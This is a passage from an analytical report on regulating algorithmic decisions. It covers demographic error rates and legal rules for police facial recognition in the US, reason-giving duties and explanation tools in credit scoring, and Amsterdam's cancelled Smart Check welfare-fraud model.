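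They counted false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, separately from false positives, where it matches pictures of two different people. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. On the immigration portraits, false positives were most common among people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. On American mugshots, the false positive rate was highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people.

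However, a few developers had supplied search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives. Critics of the technology quoted the factor of 100, while the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, wrote that the software worked far better across racial groups than people had been led to believe. The study supports both claims because it covered good and bad algorithms. A police force normally uses only one algorithm, and Grother and colleagues advised owners to find out how their own performs, preferably on their own pictures.

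These figures are all out of date. NIST still tests new algorithms, in a program now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and publishes their error rates by demographic group. The leading algorithms now miss the right person in well under 1% of searches when both pictures are good mugshots. Many still produce more false positives for some groups than for others, though the best have low rates for every group.

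### Against better recognition of Black faces

Some people did not want the error rates fixed. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the Black programmer Nabil Hassein argued that the technology's large-scale users would mostly be police forces and governments that oppress Black people. He objected to perfecting a tool of surveillance, as Powles and Nissenbaum did a year later, and concluded that Black people should fight the technology instead of asking developers to include them in the training data.

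The usual reply is that the police already search for Black people with existing software. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that a group can be rare in the test data and still be a frequent target. They cite a 2016 investigation that found that police face databases covered at least 117 million Americans, and that African Americans were more likely than others to be searched for. If nobody measures the errors, the people harmed by them cannot prove that the software is at fault.

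The NIST results strengthen this reply because they show which errors Black people faced. On mugshots, Black faces had the lowest false negative rates of any group but elevated false positive rates. The software was therefore already good at finding Black people in police photographs, but it was prone to confusing them with one another. Fixing that would spare innocent people without helping the police to track anyone. Grother and colleagues caution that the low false negative rate might reflect a shorter time between photographs. In the border pictures, the algorithms more often failed to recognise people born in Africa and the Caribbean, which fits Hassein's argument better.

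Hassein's argument is strongest on how much the police will use the technology. As with the British cameras, greater accuracy may lead the police to use it more, and they will still choose whom to search for. The auditors came to share much of this concern. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru called for closing the gaps in error rates and for monitoring both how accurate these systems are and how the police use them. In May 2019 Buolamwini urged a committee of the House of Representatives to back a moratorium on police use. In June 2020 Gebru told the New York Times that police use should be banned for the time being, and that even perfect facial recognition could be misused.

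Researchers can publish an audit and oppose the deployment without contradiction, because measuring a fault is different from repairing it. Opponents can use a measurement as easily as vendors can, but adding Black faces to the training data, which Hassein objected to, mainly helps the vendor.

### City bans and company pauses

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The ordinance's main reasons were that the technology would worsen racial injustice and that it threatened people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. Better software might partly answer the first objection but not the second. Other cities followed, including Boston and Portland, Oregon, in 2020.

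Three large companies stopped or restricted sales of facial recognition in the same week of June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its software, which it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

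Buolamwini's audits had covered all three companies and made their products an embarrassment. But the timing suggests that the protests mattered more, since IBM and Microsoft had already greatly reduced the errors before they withdrew. The withdrawals had little effect on what the police could buy, because specialist companies such as Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs copied from the internet, kept selling.

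Two years later, some governments were lifting their bans or letting them expire. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) links the change to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers. New Orleans lifted its ban in July 2022 to let police search for suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 the Washington Post revealed that officers there had also been receiving live alerts from a private network of cameras, a much broader use than the council had approved. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

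### Washington State's testing law

In March 2020 Washington State, which had never had a state-wide ban, passed a law that let public agencies use facial recognition under certain conditions. The law's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft, and the company supported the bill. Vendors must let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups, and if a test reveals a serious difference, the vendor must plan how to reduce it. Agencies must publish a report on their intended use and test the software under working conditions before relying on it for important decisions about people. They generally need a warrant for ongoing surveillance.

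Buolamwini and Gebru could audit Microsoft, IBM and Face++ because those companies offered their software to the public, and they left out Google because it had no such product. Police software is often harder for outsiders to access, so without a right to test like the one in Washington's rule, researchers may only be able to audit companies that make testing easy.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington still opposed the law and wanted a moratorium instead. It argued that weak rules written with the industry's support would legitimise the spread of face surveillance. Microsoft had a clear interest in this licensing effect, because it could sell under a law with conditions but not under a moratorium. Yet ten weeks after the law passed, Microsoft announced that it would not sell to the police until there was a national law, so it did not treat its home state's conditions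 as sufficient. The state law also did not prevent stricter local rules, and in 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own departments from using facial recognition.

### Virginia's ban and its replacement

Virginia is the clearest American case of a technical standard replacing a ban. Concern about secrecy prompted the ban more than concern about bias. Campus Safety Magazine's *Virginia Lawmakers Ban Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that Delegate Lashrecse Aird drafted the bill after a newspaper found that gang detectives in Norfolk had been using the technology. The final version passed the House 99 to 1 and the Senate unanimously, and police lobbyists hardly resisted it, according to The Progress-Index (2021).

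From 1 July 2021, a Virginia law barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless the state legislature expressly allowed it. Any system the legislature allowed had to be under the police department's exclusive control. EPIC's *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) says this requirement would have ruled out Clearview AI. The law exempted the State Police.

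The legislature voted to lift the ban after only eight months. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Delegate Marcia Price brought up Robert Williams in the debate. Williams is a Black man whom Detroit police had arrested for stealing from a watch shop after facial recognition software matched grainy security footage to his driving-licence photograph. When he denied the theft, an officer told him that "the computer said you did". The ACLU of Virginia called the technology invasive and untested. But majorities of both parties voted for the new law, and the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) notes that every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus did too. The association calls it the strictest law of its kind in the country.

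The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* covers campus police and parallels the section on local police. It lists 14 permitted uses, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a body, and an officer who searches for any other purpose commits a crime. Police may not track people in real time or cite a match as grounds for an arrest or search warrant.

The software must also have scored at least 98% "true positives" on at least one relevant set of photographs in a NIST evaluation, with "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

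### What 98% measures

The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the software matches two pictures of the same person. It does not measure false positives, the errors that lead to the arrest of innocent people. NIST had found that these errors differed most between groups. Only the rule about minimal variation could cover them, and the law puts no number on "minimal". The legislature had no existing number to borrow, because Grother and colleagues had noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference was tolerable for any use of biometrics.

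Virginia's purchasing officials had to turn the law into a list of approved products. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) says an algorithm qualifies if it reaches 98% accuracy on three sets of photographs in NIST's database searches, or on five sets in its one-to-one comparisons. An algorithm can therefore qualify on one-to-one comparisons, which is how a phone checks its owner's face, without reaching 98% in the database searches that detectives run.

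For database searches, the officials counted a success when the right person came first on the list, however weak the resemblance. Without a minimum similarity score, the software always returns a match, even when the person in the picture is not in the database. Suppose a police department makes 1,000 searches and the person is in the database half the time. Software that scores 98% on Virginia's test would put the right person first in 490 searches and the wrong person first in 510. A perfect score would prevent only 10 of those 510 errors, because in the other 500 searches the person is not in the database.

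A department can reduce false matches by setting a minimum similarity score, or by having a careful examiner reject weak candidates. Grother and colleagues write that when the software always returns a list, how people respond to it is what matters, and they cite evidence that people are often bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. Virginia's officials warn in their directive that fair results also depend on trained examiners, good policy and sound investigation.

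The NIST study also used no pictures from surveillance cameras or the internet. An algorithm that scores 98% on mugshots, which police take from the front in good light, may do much worse on footage like the watch shop's.

The law's ban on using a match to justify a warrant addresses the officers' mistakes more directly, but police can get round it without meaning to. Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had only seen the footage, and she picked him out. Software that looks for similar faces will tend to find an innocent person who resembles the thief, so a witness may well make the same mistake. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed to stop arresting people based on a line-up that follows directly from a facial recognition search.

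Accuracy tests also can't determine whom the police should search for. If police run more searches for Black suspects, or search mugshots in which Black people are overrepresented, software that is equally accurate for all races will still produce more false matches for Black people. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, criticizes the Virginia bill for lacking Washington's protection for people engaged in lawful activities such as protest.

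The standard was probably not hard to meet. Some algorithms already had false negative rates below 0.5% in 2019, and the June 2025 list included one from Clearview AI, whose product the 2021 law would have kept out. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a guide for prosecutors and police, makes the law appear to require 98% accuracy "across all demographic groups", but the law sets no minimum for any group.

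### What the police did with the permission

Virginia's police hardly used facial recognition. The law required departments to publish their searches each year and the state to analyse them, including how accuracy varied between groups. Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found no searches to analyse because no department had reported any in 2023 or 2024. The State Police reported none from 2022 to 2024 and gave up their software in March 2024.

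The puzzled officials surveyed 199 departments and got usable answers from 154. Only three said they had used facial recognition. Two had not reported it because they wanted to protect investigations, which the law allows, and the third did not know that it had to report, so the public record had missed all three. A newspaper had exposed the Norfolk detectives, and there may be other users among the departments that did not answer, but the true number is probably small.

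Of the 132 departments that had never considered the technology, 67 said they lacked the money and 57 had not thought about it. Only eight complained about the policy or reporting rules. Most departments, then, had gone without facial recognition for reasons other than the ban, and lifting it changed little. Virginia's accuracy standard made facial recognition acceptable to legislators, but few police departments had the money or the inclination to deploy it.

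The legislature had set the 2022 law to expire on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia shows the 2021 ban on campus police returning that day, and since the whole 2022 law expired, the ban on city and county police should have returned too. The 2021 ban never covered the State Police, and with the 2022 law gone, any new software they buy no longer has to meet the 98% accuracy standard.

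## Credit scoring: explanation tools and the duty to give reasons

Virginia made accuracy the condition for police facial recognition, but American credit law requires explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has also required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. A lender therefore can't lawfully leave refusals to a model that nobody can explain, however well it predicts who will repay. No American law requires the developer of a language model to explain each answer before releasing the model.

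Regulation B, which puts the act into practice, requires accurate reasons but little detail. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The first letter need not contain any reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that lets lenders instead tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for the reasons.

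These rules suited the scorecards that lenders used at the time, which award points for each feature of an application and add them up. The CFPB lets a lender find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each feature with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and reporting the largest shortfalls.

The two methods can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 15 for length of credit history. If all applicants average 28 and 25, the larger shortfall is in length of history. If those who only just passed average 32 and 24, the larger shortfall is in payment history. The regulation allows either method, and any other that gives similar results.

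A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of features, and the effect of each can depend on all the others, so there is no column of points to compare. Researchers therefore developed tools that estimate, after the model has made a decision, how much each feature contributed to it.

### Dividing a score among features

The most popular of these tools use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee applied it to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and released software called SHAP, which divides a model's score among its features in the same way.

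To calculate a feature's Shapley value, the tool adds the features one at a time, records how much the score changes when it adds that feature, and averages the change over every possible order. Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 50 with neither income nor debt counted, 60 with income alone, 40 with debt alone and 45 with both.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
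| Income first, then debt | +10 | −15 |
| Debt first, then income | +5 | −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +7.5 | −12.5 |

The two values sum to −5, which is the change from 50 to 45. Debt is the only feature that lowered the score, so the lender would give it as the reason.

The order matters because the features interact. Income alone adds 10 points and debt alone takes away 10, so without an interaction the final score would be 50. The interaction lowers it by 5 points, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two features as a reasonable convention, not a fact about the applicant.

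"Not counted" also needs a definition, because the model can't produce a score with a feature missing. The tool usually fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results, so the explanation depends on which applicants the tool uses. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average, which is the number lenders already compared under Regulation B. SHAP therefore looked like an extension of an approved method, but it takes far more computation. Ten features have 3.6 million orders, so the tools rely on estimates or on shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

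The Shapley value is a poor guide to what an applicant should do next. Suppose the pass mark in the example is 58. Adding back the 12.5 points for debt gives 57.5, which is still a refusal. But the model's score with only income counted is 60, which is a pass and roughly what the applicant would get with typical debts.

### From encouragement to warnings

The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, a 2020 blog post, encouraged lenders to use AI. The bureau worried that legal uncertainty was slowing them down. It said the rules were flexible because a lender need not explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness, and that explanation tools held "great promise". It also offered legal protection to companies that wanted to test new kinds of notice. But the questions it still wanted to explore included the tools' accuracy, particularly on complex models.

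Despite this barrier, the online lender Upstart was already using machine learning in 2017, when the bureau gave it a no-action letter stating that staff did not intend to take enforcement action. Explanation tools probably mattered more to cautious banks, whose lawyers wanted a way to state the required reasons in letters to applicants.

Under new leadership, the bureau became much less encouraging. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not defend itself by saying it did not understand its own model. In a footnote, the bureau observed that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model. Lenders had to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. The bureau also added a notice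 to the 2020 blog post saying that the post's description of the law was incomplete.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed lenders who picked the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a model rejects applicants because of their profession, the bureau wrote, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop or the goods.

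Under both circulars, a lender could use SHAP or any other tool if its explanations were accurate, but the bureau never specified how to test their accuracy. Some lenders seem not to have tested it. In its *Supervisory Highlights* of January 2025, the bureau reported that some credit scoring models had more than 1,000 inputs, and that examiners had told lenders to validate their methods for choosing the reasons.

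Four months later, on 12 May 2025, the bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that it would not rely on the documents in the meantime. The act and the regulation still require accurate reasons, so the barrier remains, though lenders have less reason to fear federal enforcement. Private lawyers can still enforce the requirement, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) published advice on using the withdrawn documents in court.

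### How well the tools work

The most relevant test is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and Spiess, 2022), a study by Stanford researchers and the non-profit research group FinRegLab. They used credit bureau records to build models, ranging from simple regressions to complex machine learning, that predicted credit card default. They then tested open-source explanation tools and products from seven companies.

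For the refusal letters, Blattner and colleagues used each tool to identify the features that had lowered an applicant's score the most. They checked whether those features drove the model's predictions and whether different tools picked the same ones. Some tools reliably found important features, even in the complex models. But quality varied, the tools sometimes picked different features, and none was best at every task. The companies had chosen to take part, so the products that lenders buy may be worse on average.

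This is good evidence that complex models can be explained, at least partly. A lender that picks a good tool and tests it on its own model can probably name factors that mattered. The evidence is weaker that these factors are *the* principal reasons, because several different lists may be defensible.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including one of German credit applicants. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most and even about whether a feature had raised or lowered a prediction. Of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their own work. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust, most used rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method, or did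 not know how to choose.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Two methods may address slightly different questions, as the two scorecard methods do, and if "credit card balances" and "share of credit limit used" move together, it hardly matters which one appears in the letter. But when the lists differ in substance, the lender can pick the tool that gives the least embarrassing reasons. The applicant sees only one list, and an explanation can even make a discriminatory model look fair.

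### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders should not need these tools. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin points out that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, the lender could use the explanation instead. If it is right for 90% of refused applicants, one refusal letter in ten is misleading, and applicants can't tell which ones. Rudin wants lenders to use models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard.

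The argument needs a small qualification, because any letter with four reasons is a summary, even when the model is a scorecard. But the lender or an examiner can check a scorecard's summary against the whole calculation, while with an opaque model they have to check one approximation against another or run experiments on the model, as Blattner and colleagues did.

Rudin also claims that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, as credit files do. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box models, using data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit. Rudin's team built an interpretable model instead, which grouped the features into ten sub-scores and then combined the sub-scores. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models the team could build.

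One competition with 23 features isn't conclusive. *Cost of Explainability in AI* (Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas, 2023) used data on more than 50,000 loans and other credit exposures, and found that the best opaque model earned 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points a year more than the best interpretable one. That is $1.50 to $2 for every $1,000 lent, which is small for a borrower but worth having for a large bank.

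### Wider access to credit

The main reply to Rudin is that complex models could help lenders approve people whom they would turn away using simpler ones. In July 2026, Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that AI could help banks reach people who have little or no credit history but enough cash flow to repay a loan (Bowman, 2026, *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*). She also said that credit decisions raise harder legal problems than other uses of AI. Many people could benefit. In its 2020 post, the CFPB cited 26 million American adults with no credit record and another 19 million with too little information for a common scoring model. The bureau has since corrected the first figure, and in 2025 it estimated that about 7 million adults had no record in 2020.

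Upstart provided the most quoted evidence. In 2019 the bureau published results from the company showing that its model would approve 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. If those figures are right, refusing to let Upstart use its model would have cost many borrowers money. But the company ran the comparison itself. Its model also differed from the traditional one in using both machine learning and extra data, such as applicants' education and employment, and the figures don't show how much of the gain came from each.

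*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of the method by giving a simple statistical model and a machine-learning model the same data on millions of American mortgages. The machine-learning model predicted default somewhat better and would have led to slightly more lending overall. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to gain from the change, and the gaps in interest rates widened.

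Extra data may do more to widen access to credit than a more complex model would. Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) found that credit scores were less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contained less information and not because the models fitted them badly. A more complex model can't recover information that isn't in the file. Bank account records could supply some of it, and an interpretable model can use those too. The prospect of wider access is therefore a good reason to collect better data, but so far a fairly weak reason to accept models that need a separate tool to explain them.

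### Form and purpose

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB drew on court rulings and a Senate report to explain why lenders must give reasons. Knowing they must explain their decisions should make lenders less inclined to discriminate. The reasons also help applicants correct a mistake or improve their chances next time.

Explanation tools can help applicants correct mistakes in their credit records. If the tool has identified the right factor, someone who has never missed a payment but receives a letter citing missed payments knows what to dispute. The tools are less useful to applicants who want to improve their chances next time. The law does not require lenders to say how far an applicant fell short, and a factor's Shapley value would be a misleading measure of that. But the same lenders' letters gave just as little detail when they used scorecards.

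The tools help least with preventing discrimination. The duty to give reasons was supposed to prevent it by making lenders defend their reasons. A tool can now generate reasons for thousands of refusals without anyone at the lender asking why a factor is in the model. A careful lender could use the same tool during development to find and remove suspicious factors, but the duty doesn't require that.

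A single letter also can't show that a factor such as length of residence excludes one group more than another, which takes a bias audit to detect. Blattner and colleagues found that removing the features their tools identified as causing a disparity was a poor way to reduce it. Automatically searching for a fairer model of similar accuracy worked better.

Federal law now gives lenders less reason to look for such disparities. In April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking rule that hurt one group more than others without a good business reason. The summary of the changes in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to the duty to give reasons. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts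 association of community developers sued over the new rule in October.

State law may fill part of the gap. In its analysis *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the law firm Steptoe expects more enforcement by states and private plaintiffs. It cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

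The tools thus satisfied the duty to give reasons in form but served only part of its purpose. They made complex models easier to defend to a lender's lawyers, and a lender that tests its tool properly can send applicants true reasons. But true reasons do not show that the model is fair, and the tools let lenders keep sending letters without understanding their own decisions.

According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors. Applicants will then be able to find a wrong entry even if the explanation tool misses it, though checking could take a long time if the model has 1,000 inputs.

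## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: safety work that ended in cancellation

Rudin wanted lenders to use models that people can follow. The city of Amsterdam chose such a model for Smart Check, a system for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. City staff tested it for bias, corrected some of the bias they found and tried it on real applicants. The trial went badly, and the city cancelled the project in November 2023. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which came from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

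### The benefits scandal and the SyRI ruling

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

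The national government also had a system called SyRI, which combined records from different agencies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague barred its use. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life, partly because the government kept the risk model secret and outsiders could not check how it chose people. Like the Bridges ruling on police cameras, the decision left open the possibility that a better-designed system would be lawful.

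Some cities kept using their own systems. Written questions in the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked how Rotterdam's system could be reconciled with the SyRI ruling and why it was still called a pilot after four years of selecting welfare recipients for checks. Rotterdam later told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

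Fear of another scandal was the barrier to scoring welfare applicants in Amsterdam, though no court had forbidden it. The Smart Check team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the model's bias.

### How the model worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. The investigator may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Applicants may be waiting for money they need during an investigation, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

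Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a category that includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as proxies such as postcodes.

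The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate curve for each feature. Each curve shows how much an applicant's value for that feature raises or lowers the score, and the model adds up these amounts. A caseworker can therefore see what each feature contributed without a separate explanation tool, much as on a credit scorecard. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

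The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices along with their expertise. The city admitted that its staff's judgments of what was worth investigating were partly subjective. The training data were also unrepresentative of real applications. More than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

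### The reviewers and the welfare recipients

Amsterdam sought advice from its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. Staff also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve of the plan. The council first heard about it in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the city cut the number of features and dropped age, partly because of the council's comments. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It said only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate. It then withdrew from the project.

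The city could answer the point about proportion, because caseworkers already looked at every application and a model that halved the number of investigations would have made the system less intrusive. It had no such answer for people who thought the city should not score them at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

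The city used the council's advice on how to build Smart Check but overruled its advice not to build it. Open Research Amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), published after the cancellation, credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use.

### What counts as a fair error

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

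The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased the other way, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

Whether a model is biased depends on how one counts its mistakes. The table uses Lighthouse's figures to compare the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways. A "sound" application is one that did not need investigating.

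| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

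That is a defensible choice, but it does not treat honest applicants equally. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones were sound. Both shares are low, presumably because the data contained so many suspicious cases. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure on its chosen measure from 17.7% to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch people with sound applications, compared with 26% of Dutch people with sound applications. A model that wrongly flags anyone can be equal on both measures only if the groups have the same proportion of sound applications.

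### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the investigation-worthy cases, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the sound cases, they did the opposite.

Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western cases were investigation-worthy, compared with 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the 40 as one and a quarter, both groups have 50 investigation-worthy cases. Counting each of the 40 sound non-Western cases as one and a quarter and each of the 60 sound Western ones as five-sixths gives both groups 50 sound cases too. Nationality is not an input to the model, but training on the weighted cases makes it less likely to treat features that are common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

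It seemed to work. On the city's measure, the model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. De Koning said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

But the team had corrected the model only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was informally advising the city, warned officials that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Nobody can test every such combination, because the groups soon become too small.

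The city was more confident in its entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. It claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics" and judges applications better than a staff member. The entry still lists these advantages, although it marks the system as out of use.

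### The live pilot

For about three months in mid-2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation if an employee first decided that the application warranted it. A person still made the final decision on every benefit.

The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The bias had reversed since the first test and was now in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

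The model was also ineffective. It mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Accounts differ on how direct this comparison was. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could only compare the model with their earlier results.

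The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half the cases in its training data warranted investigation. This would have made its scores too high for ordinary applicants, putting too many of them above the 0.56 threshold. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse does not offer a cause.

Some of the 22% gap between the sexes may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, the gap would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants. Caseworkers flagged about 7%, including both correct and incorrect flags.

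Amsterdam counted that doubt against the model. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". A lack of data had favoured the police in the British test of live facial recognition, but in Amsterdam the model's supporters had to show that it was fair.

### Why the city stopped

The decision was up to Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs on the city's executive. In late November 2023 he told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

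The city had said in advance that it would judge the pilot on bias and effectiveness, but it does not seem to have set a limit on how much bias it would accept. A limit would have left less to Groot Wassink's judgment. Not having one probably made no difference in this case, since the model failed on both criteria.

Cancelling the project also cost the city little. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Its own staff had built the model, so no supplier stood to lose a contract. The projected savings would have covered the project's cost in about three months, but the pilot had given the city little reason to expect them.

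Continuing the project would have been politically dangerous. Groot Wassink later told the council that a pilot with "enormous bias" would have been very hard for him to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that political pressure was mounting when officials ended the project. The childcare scandal had brought down a government less than three years earlier, so a Dutch politician had more to fear from a biased model than from a cancelled one. A company with customers waiting for its product has more to fear from cancelling.

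### Whether the process worked

There is a fairly strong case that it did. The city found a fault that its earlier tests had missed, and it stopped before the model had scored more than 1,600 people, whereas British police forces kept using their biased search tool. Amsterdam also gave outsiders its code and ran their tests on data it could not legally share, which is how others learned of the bias against parents.

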